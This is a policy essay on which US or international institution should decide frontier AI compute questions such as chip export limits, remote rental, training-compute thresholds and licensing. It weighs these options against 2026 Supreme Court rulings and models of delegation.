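# Which institution should hold authority over frontier AI compute

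## Decisions about frontier compute and who could make them

Frontier compute is the advanced chips, and the large clusters built from them, that developers use to train and run the most capable AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted who may buy these chips, and lawmakers in Europe and America have attached legal duties to models trained with very large amounts of computation. Such measures are called compute policy or compute governance. They involve at least five separate decisions, which could be made by a legislature, an executive department, an independent agency or an international body created by treaty. The best institution to make one of these decisions may be a poor choice for another.

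### Why governments can control compute at all

An AI model needs data, algorithms and compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is the easiest of these to govern. Once data or algorithms are published, anyone can easily copy them. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, so whoever has them can shut a user out by unplugging them, and nobody else can use a chip's capacity while it runs one customer's job. Training a frontier model is also hard to hide, because it takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of electricity.

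The manufacture and ownership of advanced AI chips are concentrated in a few firms. The Dutch company ASML builds the world's only extreme-ultraviolet chip-printing machines, as Reuters reported in *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026). TSMC in Taiwan manufactures around 90% of the most advanced chips, according to BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A government that wants to know how much compute OpenAI uses could therefore get most of the answer from a few cloud companies.

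No single government controls the whole chip supply chain. The United States can regulate Nvidia directly, but it has had to work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep chipmaking equipment from China, as the American Action Forum, a US think tank, notes.

Compute is also countable. The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A training run's size is the total number of FLOP it uses, and a chip's speed is the number it can do each second. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis puts Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 at 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one B200 would take about 1,400 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in American rules. A hundred thousand of them would take a little over five days. Real runs take longer because chips seldom work at their peak speed.

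Export rules rate chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, though less accurately, so multiplying by the number of bits keeps a seller from making the same chip look faster or slower by choosing a format. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, and the H200, the best chip of the company's previous generation, has a little under 16,000. In January 2026, the US adopted a limit of 21,000 for some sales to China, which falls between the two.

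A limit on each chip's performance does not cap a cluster's total computing power, however, since a buyer can connect more of the weaker chips. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimated that Chinese laboratories with H200s could build training clusters as powerful as American ones for around 50% more money. So the limit mostly makes clusters more expensive, and how much it matters depends on how many chips the government allows to be sold.

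Compute is also an imperfect basis for regulation because thresholds go out of date. BlueDot cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months. On that trend, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about an eighth as much in two years, so whoever sets a threshold would have to keep lowering it to cover equally capable models.

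### Five decisions

The oldest of the five decisions is which chips may be exported, and to whom. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides this by writing rules and granting or refusing licences. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for sales of H200s to customers in China with a review of each application on its merits. To qualify, the chip must stay under 21,000 TPP and a limit on memory bandwidth, and the exporter must make a series of certifications.

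Remote rental is also a separate decision, because a customer can use a chip without importing it. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026), reported that Chinese companies could get as much as a quarter of their computing power from abroad this way. A BIS rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to prevent such rentals.

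Another decision is how much training compute should trigger legal duties. The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, whose developers must send safety-test results and reports of serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Trump has since repealed it, though California and some other states have passed threshold laws of their own. These thresholds determine which developers must give the government information, but they don't forbid any training.

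A licence is a stronger instrument, because the activity may not go ahead without one. No federal rule requires a developer to get a licence before training a model in the United States on chips it already has. The nearest American example concerns data centres that serve Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 330 B200s or 760 H200s, a tiny fraction of a frontier cluster. Data centres that were already above that threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Some proposals go much further. Sastry and colleagues discuss one,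 which not all of them endorse, that would require several parties to consent before a risky training run could start.

The last decision is who gets scarce chips first. This is mostly a commercial matter, but the January rule on H200s gives American customers priority. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from American users. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. Governments also allocate compute by buying it. BlueDot gives the US National AI Research Resource as an example of publicly owned computing for researchers.

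The economist Scott Wallsten complains in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development* that export controls, procurement, data-centre permits and chip subsidies all shape how AI develops, but different officials handle them with little reference to one another and no common framework. His description seems right, but it is less clear whether it supports giving one institution authority over all these decisions, since export licences and research subsidies call for different skills.

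### Four possible holders

A legislature makes binding decisions by passing statutes, which in the US requires a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. An executive department issues rules and decides licence applications under powers granted by statute, and its head answers to the president. An independent agency has similar powers, but its commissioners decide by vote and are supposed to work without day-to-day direction from the president. A treaty body decides by the vote or consensus its treaty prescribes, and its decisions bind the member states, which must then apply them to companies on their territory.

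Real institutions fit these types loosely, and the agency named on a rule may not be the one that decided on it. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), BIS is formally the author of American chip rules. But BIS (2026) announced that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's advisory body.

It has become harder to say what counts as an independent agency in the United States. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes the ruling as the end of a ninety-year settlement. A commission can still have several members, technical staff and open hearings, but Congress can no longer count on the protection that made commissioners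 willing to defy the White House.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, a former antitrust official, want "an expert federal agency" for AI. They argue in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026) that technologies from the railroad to atomic power needed institutions with both authority and expertise. They were criticising a White House framework that recommended against any new federal body to write AI rules.

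### Speed, expertise, legitimacy and durability

Speed is the time from a triggering event to a binding decision, so it depends a great deal on which event is chosen. President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China, and the BIS rule took effect 38 days later, on January 15, 2026, according to dates given by the law firm Pillsbury. But the executive branch needed about four years to deal with remote rental, counting from the first broad chip controls in October 2022. A fair comparison between institutions has to start when the problem became visible, because starting at the announcement of a solution makes the institution that announced it look faster. Treaties look slow from any starting point. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, for example, came in 1963, 18 years after the first nuclear test.

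Expertise means the technical staff, information and procedures that a decision-maker can draw on. Staff can be counted, ideally against workload; BIS expected the H200 rule to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year. Information depends on what the institution can compel people to disclose. Epoch AI, working from outside, could only estimate that Google DeepMind had between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100 equivalents (a unit based on a 2022 Nvidia chip) at the end of 2025. An official who can demand the records could make a much more precise estimate. Expertise can also come from outside government, and the January rule makes exporters send their chips to an independent American laboratory for testing. A treaty body would have particular difficulty with expertise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that many mechanisms for monitoring or limiting chips exist as concepts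 or early designs, and that far fewer could be deployed now.

Democratic legitimacy is how far a decision can be traced to elected bodies, explained in public and contested by the people it affects. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) applies a similar test to the power of AI systems and the companies behind them, arguing that people accept authority when it appears reasoned, authored and answerable. A compute rule can be checked for whether elected members voted on the rule itself or only on a broad power years earlier, whether the government published its reasons, and whether a company could object before the rule applied to it. The H200 rule does reasonably well on reasons but badly on objections, because ECRA exempts such rules from the usual requirement of public notice and comment.

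Durability is how long a decision survives changes of government, lobbying and expiry dates. Measuring it takes care because a rule can stay on the books after it has stopped working. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. By May the new administration had announced that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026. The rule lasted 22 months on paper but four in practice, and the shorter period is the one that matters to a company planning a data centre.

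These qualities conflict. A public comment period improves legitimacy, but it also gives buyers notice and time to stock up before the rule takes effect. *Export Controls* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, records that BIS cited this reason for issuing its chip rules in a form that it could enforce before the comment period ended. Speed can also reduce durability, since if one administration can write a rule in 38 days, the next can withdraw it about as fast.

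Expertise and legitimacy can conflict. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which government must become more technically sophisticated to handle a new technology, but elected politicians and the public find its decisions harder to check as they become more technical. Durability can also be a disadvantage. A FLOP threshold fixed in a statute may outlast several governments yet be wrong within two years if training keeps getting more efficient. Congress appears to have noticed this problem, at least for chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the export bills now moving with the annual defence bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

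In the United States, the executive branch currently makes most of the five decisions. The EU differs most on training thresholds. Its legislature set the threshold in law and assigned an office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to receive the reports.

| Decision | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips may be exported, and to whom | BIS, under ECRA | National governments grant licences, working from a common EU list |
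| Who may rent chips remotely | BIS, for companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries | No equivalent licence |
| What training size triggers duties | No federal threshold; some state legislatures | Parliament and Council, through the AI Act (10^25 FLOP); the AI Office receives reports |
| Whether training runs or data centres need a licence | None for training runs; BIS for supplying chips to data centres that serve Chinese companies | None for training runs; national and local authorities issue building permits |
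| Who gets scarce chips first | Sellers, within the conditions BIS sets for exports to China | Sellers, unless the Council declares a supply crisis under the European Chips Act |

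## What US law lets each institution do

The US Constitution forbids some ways of assigning authority over compute, regardless of how well they might do on speed or expertise. Others are lawful but would need a new statute. The Supreme Court changed some of these limits in 2026, with a February ruling on emergency tariffs and two June rulings on when a president may dismiss officials.

### Congress delegates more easily than it takes back

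Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. That covers chip exports as well as data centres and training runs at home, so Congress could settle all five compute decisions itself by statute. But it can't tax exports, which would be an obstacle to any scheme that gives the government a share of the price of chips sold abroad.

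Congress has mostly preferred to delegate power, which is hard to supervise once someone else holds it. For about fifty years it relied on the legislative veto, a clause that let one or both chambers vote to cancel an executive decision without the president's signature. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) ended this. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, the immigration service had suspended his deportation, and the House had voted to reverse that decision. The Supreme Court held that a vote that changes a person's legal rights is legislation, so it must pass both chambers and go to the president. Chief Justice John Roberts recalled in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), one of the June rulings on dismissals, that nearly 300 legislative vetoes were at stake in *Chadha*.

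Since then, Congress has had to block executive decisions by joint resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators when everyone votes. So 146 representatives or 34 senators can keep a decision in force even if everyone else in Congress opposes it. The same is true under laws that make the executive notify Congress and wait, such as the one on arms sales. Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring in *Slaughter*, described a ratchet in which Congress can give a power away by a simple majority but may need a veto-proof one to get it back.

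Congress can keep delegated power from becoming hard to take back if it sets limits when it delegates. In the Supreme Court's February 2026 tariff ruling, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, Chief Justice Roberts listed trade laws with built-in limits. One lets the president impose an import surcharge of up to 15% for 150 days, after which only Congress can extend it. Under a similar chip statute, a BIS decision to let a new class of chip go to China would lapse after 150 days unless Congress passed a law to continue it. The president would then need majority support in both chambers to keep the decision in force, rather than the third of one chamber needed to sustain a veto. Sellers might not know on day 149 whether they could keep selling. ECRA has no such clause, and adding one would require the president's signature or a veto-proof majority. This is a good reason to attach chip bills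 to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto.

### What presidents can already do

ECRA is the main source of the executive's power over chips. It gives the president control over exports of goods, software and technology under American jurisdiction, including their resale from one foreign country to another, and the Commerce Secretary decides which items need a licence and for which buyers. ECRA has no expiry date. Its predecessor lapsed for the last time in 2001, and presidents then kept export controls in force until 2018 by declaring an emergency under IEEPA.

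Section 1762 of ECRA exempts BIS from notice and comment, and it also removes decisions under the Act from the general law that lets people sue federal agencies. A company therefore can't use that law to ask a court to strike down a chip rule as arbitrary, which is the usual complaint against a regulator. It can still argue that the rule violates the Constitution or goes beyond what ECRA authorises, and BIS must offer it a hearing before imposing a fine. If BIS refuses a licence, the company's appeal goes to a senior official of the same bureau. A company also has a reason not to sue the bureau that will decide its future licence applications.

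IEEPA reaches more kinds of transaction, but the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that originates largely abroad. He can then regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs of at least 10% on imports from nearly every country, and the rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145%. On February 20, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources* that IEEPA did not give him that power. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation". Roberts answered that "regulate" is one of nine verbs in a list, that none of the others concerns raising money, and that no earlier president had found a tariff power in the statute in almost fifty years.

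The ruling leaves chip controls largely untouched. The same passage of IEEPA expressly covers exports and lets the president act through licences. Roberts described the listed powers as ways of sanctioning foreign actors or controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce, and a ban on renting chips to Chinese companies fits that description.

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make companies fill defence orders before other orders, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without serious disruption. The 2023 executive order based its 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold on a separate section, which lets the government demand information from industry. Most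 of the Act expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

The three statutes cover the five compute decisions unevenly. Some of these entries are predictions, since no court has ruled on them.

| Decision | ECRA (2018) | IEEPA (1977) | Defense Production Act (1950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Yes, its central use | Yes, in a declared emergency | Only indirectly, by putting defence orders first |
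| Remote rental by foreign companies | Through conditions on who may receive chips; direct control is less certain | Probably, since the foreign customer has an interest in the contract | No |
| Duties triggered by training size | Not for purely domestic training | Only where there is a foreign interest | Reporting, perhaps |
| Licences for domestic training | No | No, unless a foreign interest is involved | Very doubtful |
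| Priority for scarce chips | As a condition of an export licence | No | Yes, for national defence |

### New licences under old statutes

To license domestic training runs without new legislation, a president would have to find the power in these Acts. The main obstacle would be the major questions doctrine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), the doctrine requires clear authorisation from Congress for executive action of extraordinary economic or political significance. Courts are most suspicious when an agency claims a sweeping new power under an old statute. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court refused to read a power to "waive or modify" the terms of student aid as a power to cancel $430 billion of debt.

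The justices disagree about how far the doctrine goes. According to the Congressional Research Service, only Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on it in *Learning Resources*. Elena Kagan, with Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result through an ordinary reading of IEEPA's words. Brett Kavanaugh, with Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought that IEEPA plainly authorised tariffs and that the doctrine did not apply to foreign affairs.

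The government is well placed to defend restrictions on chip exports. The three dissenters in the tariff case would presumably uphold them. Roberts rejected a foreign-affairs exception for tariffs, which the Constitution assigns to Congress alone in peacetime, but he accepted that Congress may intend to give presidents wide discretion in other foreign matters. A licence for domestic training would be far more vulnerable to legal challenge, because the foreign-affairs argument would be weak, no president has used any of these statutes to license computation, and the effects on the economy could be very large. The government's best argument would probably be that the Defense Production Act allows it to allocate "facilities", a word broad enough to include data centres. But the student-debt case shows that a broad word helps little when the power is new and enormous.

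*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) affects smaller disputes. Courts used to generally accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide the meaning themselves, though they are supposed to respect any discretion Congress gave the agency, within its limits. BIS's choice to allow one chip and refuse another should be safe, because ECRA leaves that choice to the executive. BIS would be on weaker ground if it declared that renting out computing time is itself an "export", because that depends on what the word means. The November 2026 rule largely avoids the problem, because it licenses the supply of chips and not the rental itself. The reading of ECRA behind the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic, which made the company withdraw its two newest models, might be easier to challenge.

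A government lawyer could reasonably object that *Loper Bright* interpreted the law on suing agencies, and ECRA exempts BIS from that law. The objection would probably fail, because Roberts applied the same principle in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court's other June ruling on dismissals. That case concerned a president's decision under the Federal Reserve Act, and nobody was challenging an agency rule.

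### An independent commission after *Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that this limit was unconstitutional, overturning *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so the officials who exercise it for him must answer to him, and through him to the voters.

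He counted three of the FTC's activities as executive: making binding rules, deciding cases against companies in-house, and suing in federal court. A compute commission that set a FLOP threshold, refused licences and fined violators would do much the same work. Congress could create one, but the president could dismiss its members for any reason.

The rule might not apply to a weaker body. Roberts distinguished enforcement from investigative and informative powers, which can count as helping Congress make laws. So Congress may still be able to protect the members of a body that collects training reports and advises lawmakers, but not the members of one that can stop a training run.

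Both sides in *Slaughter* argued about legitimacy. Roberts argued that voters need to know whom to blame and whom to fire, and that insulating an agency from the president doesn't take it out of politics, because it usually gives Congress more influence over it. Sotomayor, dissenting with Kagan and Jackson, replied that continuity and impartial administration matter too, and that voters benefit when some decisions don't depend on who is in favour at the White House. She named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where Trump had already dismissed a commissioner in 2025, among the agencies now likely to fall under full presidential control.

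Sotomayor also argued that presidents had always influenced protected agencies. They chose the FTC's chair, influenced its budget and changed its priorities from one administration to the next. This is a good answer to the charge that the commissioners were unaccountable, but it also suggests that removal protection did less to keep policy stable than its admirers claimed. Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, worried about the accumulation of power. A company that has offended the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, but the president can now direct all of them. A new compute commission would also be under the president's control, so it would do little to separate the power to license chips from the powers to sue and prosecute.

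### What a compute commission could still use

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists tools that the ruling appears to leave intact, including quorum rules, supermajority votes, Senate consent and procedural requirements. For example, if a compute commission had five members, no more than three from one party, and needed four present to act, one party's members could not act by themselves.

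A president who dismisses the two members of the other party leaves the commission with three, and it can't act until the Senate confirms a replacement. He can't fill the gap himself, because the law on temporary appointments excludes commissions like this one. This quorum rule restrains him much more under a system of licences than under a system of prohibitions. If every sale of advanced chips to China needs the commission's approval, sales stop while it lacks a quorum, so a president who wants them has a reason to keep it staffed. If training runs are lawful until the commission objects, he can suspend regulation by dismissing two people.

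Some of the harm from a stalled commission would fall on companies. *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), from the law firm DLA Piper, already advises clients to allow for delays when dismissals leave agencies without a quorum.

Requiring four votes for any decision would add a check on the majority, because at least one vote would have to come from the minority party. The statute would have to require four votes regardless of how many commissioners remain. If it required only four fifths of the remaining members, a president could weaken the rule by dismissing commissioners. Even with a fixed requirement, a president could try to fill the minority seats with people who belong to the other party in name only. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules might stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all. They could also face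 a constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, but a rule that gives a minority commissioner a veto over the president's majority is closer to the kind of limit that *Slaughter* condemned.

Fixed terms alone now give officials little protection. Roberts explained in a footnote to *Cook* that, without protection from removal, a term limits how long an official can serve but doesn't guarantee that they will serve that long. Staggered terms still mean that a new president inherits some of his predecessor's appointees and has to dismiss them openly to remove them. That has a political downside, but Trump evidently accepted it at the FTC, which now has two members, both Republicans.

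Senate consent is a sturdier check because it doesn't depend on keeping anyone in office. Fifty-one senators can reject a nominee, and if the commission lacks a quorum, they can keep it idle by rejecting new nominees. But they can't make the president keep a commissioner they like.

*Slaughter* weakens ordinary procedural requirements less than it weakens Congress's other tools. Without creating a commission, Congress can require an agency to publish its evidence, accept comments, give written reasons and submit to court review. These requirements bind officials equally whether or not they answer to the president. ECRA currently exempts BIS from most of them, so Congress could probably do more for the legitimacy of chip rules by repealing that exemption than by moving the same powers to a new agency. Repeal would slow rulemaking and allow some of the stockpiling that BIS has tried to prevent.

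The first of two more speculative designs is a separate tribunal to hear appeals from companies that have lost licence decisions. In *Slaughter*, Roberts left open whether Congress may protect judges from removal if they sit on specialised courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court. Sotomayor doubted that his reasoning could justify such an exception. A protected tribunal would not make policy, but it could stop BIS from treating similar applicants differently.

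The other is a fallback clause in the statute, under which the commission's powers would lapse, or return to narrower limits, if its members lost their protection from removal. When the Supreme Court finds a removal protection unconstitutional, it usually strikes out the protection and leaves the agency's powers standing, so the president ends up with powers that Congress meant to keep from him. Courts usually try to honour fallback clauses. Narrowing the powers would be safer than ending them, because a lapse could leave nobody in charge of chips.

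None of these devices protects the staff, who hold most of the expertise. According to the law firm Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026), the June rulings didn't settle the status of lower-ranking officers and civil servants, and they open the way for arguments that the president may remove them too. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule had already moved tens of thousands more positions into a category without the usual civil-service protection. An engineer who can compare chip designs can earn much more in industry, so a less secure government job will be harder to fill.

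### Why the Federal Reserve exception probably stops short of compute

On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court held, 5–4, that Congress may require good cause for removing a Federal Reserve governor. Trump had tried to dismiss one governor, Lisa Cook, in August 2025 over alleged mortgage fraud. The majority let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues because he hadn't given her notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. They did not decide whether he has good cause to remove her.

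An advocate of an independent compute regulator could draw an analogy to a national bank. The founders feared that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin such a bank. A licence to sell chips can be worth billions of dollars, and suspicion of favouritism could do similar damage to export policy. Sotomayor asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why the principle should apply only to agencies that influence monetary policy.

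The answer in *Cook* rests mostly on history. Roberts relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and kept largely free of presidential control. *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) suggests that courts may look for similar founding-era precedents when other officials claim protection from removal. Compute has no such precedent, and the closest parallel in early trade law favours the president, because in 1794 Congress authorised George Washington to lay embargoes on shipping when Congress was not in session.

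Congress couldn't get round this by giving chip licensing to the Federal Reserve. In a footnote, Roberts wrote that the ruling didn't suggest Congress could assign the Fed additional regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Jones Day reports that Barrett, dissenting, asked whether all of the Fed's existing powers would pass that test. Roberts and Kavanaugh were the only justices in both majorities. The three *Slaughter* dissenters would need both of them, or someone less likely, to create an exception for compute, and neither has shown any interest in widening the Fed's exception.

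### Treaties and pledges

A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block it. A president can instead ask both chambers to approve an international agreement by ordinary majorities. The United States has joined most of its large trade agreements this way, including the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993. The Constitution doesn't mention these congressional-executive agreements, but courts have declined to strike them down. Arms control agreements usually go to the Senate as treaties, but both chambers approved the 1972 interim agreement that limited American and Soviet missile launchers. A compute agreement could plausibly take either route. The president can also make a non-binding pledge alone, perhaps in days, but the next president can ignore it.

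An approved agreement would not by itself give an international body authority over American companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not enforceable law in American courts, because the treaties behind it needed legislation that Congress had not passed. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that American judges could not enforce as law the decisions that parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, had made after the United States ratified it. A treaty body that kept revising a compute threshold, for example by lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, would probably have to wait for Congress or an American agency to adopt each new number.

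Leaving a treaty is much easier than joining one. Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and when members of Congress sued, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who was right. George W. Bush also acted on his own authority when he withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2023 Congress passed a law prohibiting presidents from withdrawing from NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has tested that law, but Congress could pass a similar one for a compute treaty. If Congress had also passed a statute to carry out the treaty, that statute would remain in force after a withdrawal unless Congress had tied the two together. American companies might therefore have to keep obeying limits that their foreign competitors no longer shared.

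## Models of delegation and the statistics on how long rules last

Congress can write compute rules itself or delegate them to someone who knows more about chips. Political scientists and economists have built simple models of that choice. Other researchers have measured how long agencies, executive orders, federal programmes and treaties last, and their figures are the closest thing to hard evidence on durability.

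### A fixed rule or an informed agent

Epstein and O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999) sets out the standard model. A legislature has to set a policy, such as the performance limit for chips sold to China, before it knows the conditions in which the policy will apply. It can write a fixed rule, which will be wrong when conditions are unusual, or it can authorise an agent, such as BIS, that will see the conditions first but wants a slightly different policy. The agent's choice will then always differ from what the legislature wants by the same amount in the same direction.

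Suppose the best limit is equally likely to be anywhere between -1 (much tighter than today's) and 1 (much looser). The legislature's loss is the square of the gap between the actual limit and the best one, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss. The best fixed rule is 0, and its average loss is 1/3. An agent who knows the best limit but has a bias of b always sets the limit too loose by b, so the loss is b squared. The legislature does better by delegating when b squared is less than 1/3, which means a bias below 0.577. With a bias of 0.4, for example, the loss is 0.16, about half that of the fixed rule. Legislators who are uncertain enough about the best limit can therefore do better by delegating to an agent who disagrees with them on every decision.

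The result depends heavily on how little the legislators know. If they knew only whether the limit should be tighter or looser than today's, they could set it at -0.5 or 0.5, and their average loss would fall to 1/12. They would then do worse by delegating to the agent with a bias of 0.4. A few good engineers on a congressional committee's staff could therefore change the result, even if BIS did nothing differently.

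The agent may also be replaced. Let q be the chance that a successor with a bias of 0.9 will be in charge when the decision is made. The expected loss from delegating is 0.16 × (1 − q) + 0.81 × q, which exceeds 1/3 once q passes about 27%. The White House changed parties at five of the seven elections from 2000 to 2024, but this is only a rough guide to q, because a new party doesn't always bring a new chip policy and presidents change their own minds. Still, it is hard to argue that the chance of a very different successor is safely below 27%.

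Legislators can protect themselves and still delegate. Suppose the statute forbids the agent from setting a limit looser than 0.6. The cap reduces the expected loss under the first agent from 0.16 to about 0.12, and under the successor from 0.81 to about 0.42. Delegation then beats the fixed rule as long as q is below about 72%.

Laussel and Long (2019) studied voters delegating to a politician whose preferences they can't fully see, and found that the best arrangement sets both a floor and a cap on the politician's choices. The permitted range should be wider when voters are less certain about the state of the world, and narrower when they are less certain about the politician. Compute policy involves a lot of both kinds of uncertainty, so one result favors a wider range and the other a narrower one. A statutory ban on selling China any chip above a stated performance, with BIS free to decide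 about the rest, would be such a cap. But the model has only one period, so its cap never goes out of date, whereas a cap written in TPP would.

### How much discretion Congress has given

Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, tested their theory on 257 major US laws passed between 1947 and 1992. For each law, they calculated the share of provisions that gave the executive some power to decide. They reduced that share according to how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law contained, such as expiry dates, required hearings and reports to Congress. A law with 40% delegating provisions and seven of the 14 constraints scores 20%. Scores averaged 18% and were about four percentage points lower when the president's party did not control both chambers of Congress.

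Congress also gave agencies more discretion on complicated subjects. The researchers measured complexity by how many hearings the responsible committees held. Congress gave the least discretion on taxes, Social Security and the minimum wage, while many of the highest discretion scores were for defence, health and the environment. The researchers explain this by electoral incentives. Legislators get little credit when airlines are safe and a lot of blame after a crash, so they let an agency handle airline safety. Tax law lets them give valuable favours to particular industries, so they write the details themselves.

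Compute is as technical as airline safety, but a chip licence can be worth as much to one company as a tax break. If the theory is right, Congress should become less willing to leave chip exports to BIS as the money at stake grows, whatever it thinks of BIS's competence.

The statistics are less persuasive than the theory. The score gives a clause about annual reports the same weight as a clause that lets the president stop exports, so it is a poor measure of how much power a law transfers. A four-point average difference also does not show how much discretion a compute statute should contain.

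### Officials who are meant to disagree

In the basic model, an agent's different goals only harm the legislature, so it should pick the agent who agrees with it most. *Theories of Delegation*, a survey of these models, calls this the ally principle. The principle can fail when the legislature has trouble keeping its own promises.

In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used the example of a flood plain to show how a government can make a sensible decision at every step and still end up with the outcome it wanted to avoid. The government doesn't want houses there, so it announces that it won't build flood defences. If people build houses anyway, its best choice is to protect them. People can see this in advance, so they build.

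Chip policy has the same structure. Suppose the government says it will never allow a certain chip to go to China, so that manufacturers won't plan production for that market. If a manufacturer makes a million of them anyway, refusing the licences means unsold stock and lost jobs. The manufacturer knows that an official who weighs the costs again at that point may well approve the sale.

In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed that the government appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and let that person set policy without interference. Firms and workers then expect low inflation, which makes it easier to achieve. The drawback is that the banker does too little in a recession, so the ideal appointee is stricter on inflation than the public but still cares about unemployment. The equivalent for compute would be a licensing official who is more reluctant to approve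 exports than Congress is.

Appointing a strict official works only if nobody can replace the official when the strictness starts to hurt. Since *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the head of almost any regulator other than the Federal Reserve, so Congress could create the post but couldn't make the promise of strictness credible. Putting the prohibition in the statute would be more convincing, but it would prevent the official from responding to surprises.

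### Agencies designed by whoever won

Kydland, Prescott and Rogoff treat independence as a way to help the public. The political scientist Terry Moe, who is more cynical, argues that groups in power expect to lose it one day, so they design agencies to protect what they have won from the next government. They write detailed mandates, fix terms of office and require party balance, accepting that the agency may work badly as a result. In a passage that Epstein and O'Halloran quote, he describes agencies as "knowingly burdened with cumbersome, complicated, technically inappropriate structures".

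Harry Truman is an example of how a politician's view of agency independence depends on the office he holds. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, recounts that Truman, as a senator in the 1930s, wanted an independent commission to regulate waterways because he thought transport should be "no political football". As president, he complained that transport policy was fragmented and came to support a single department that would answer to him.

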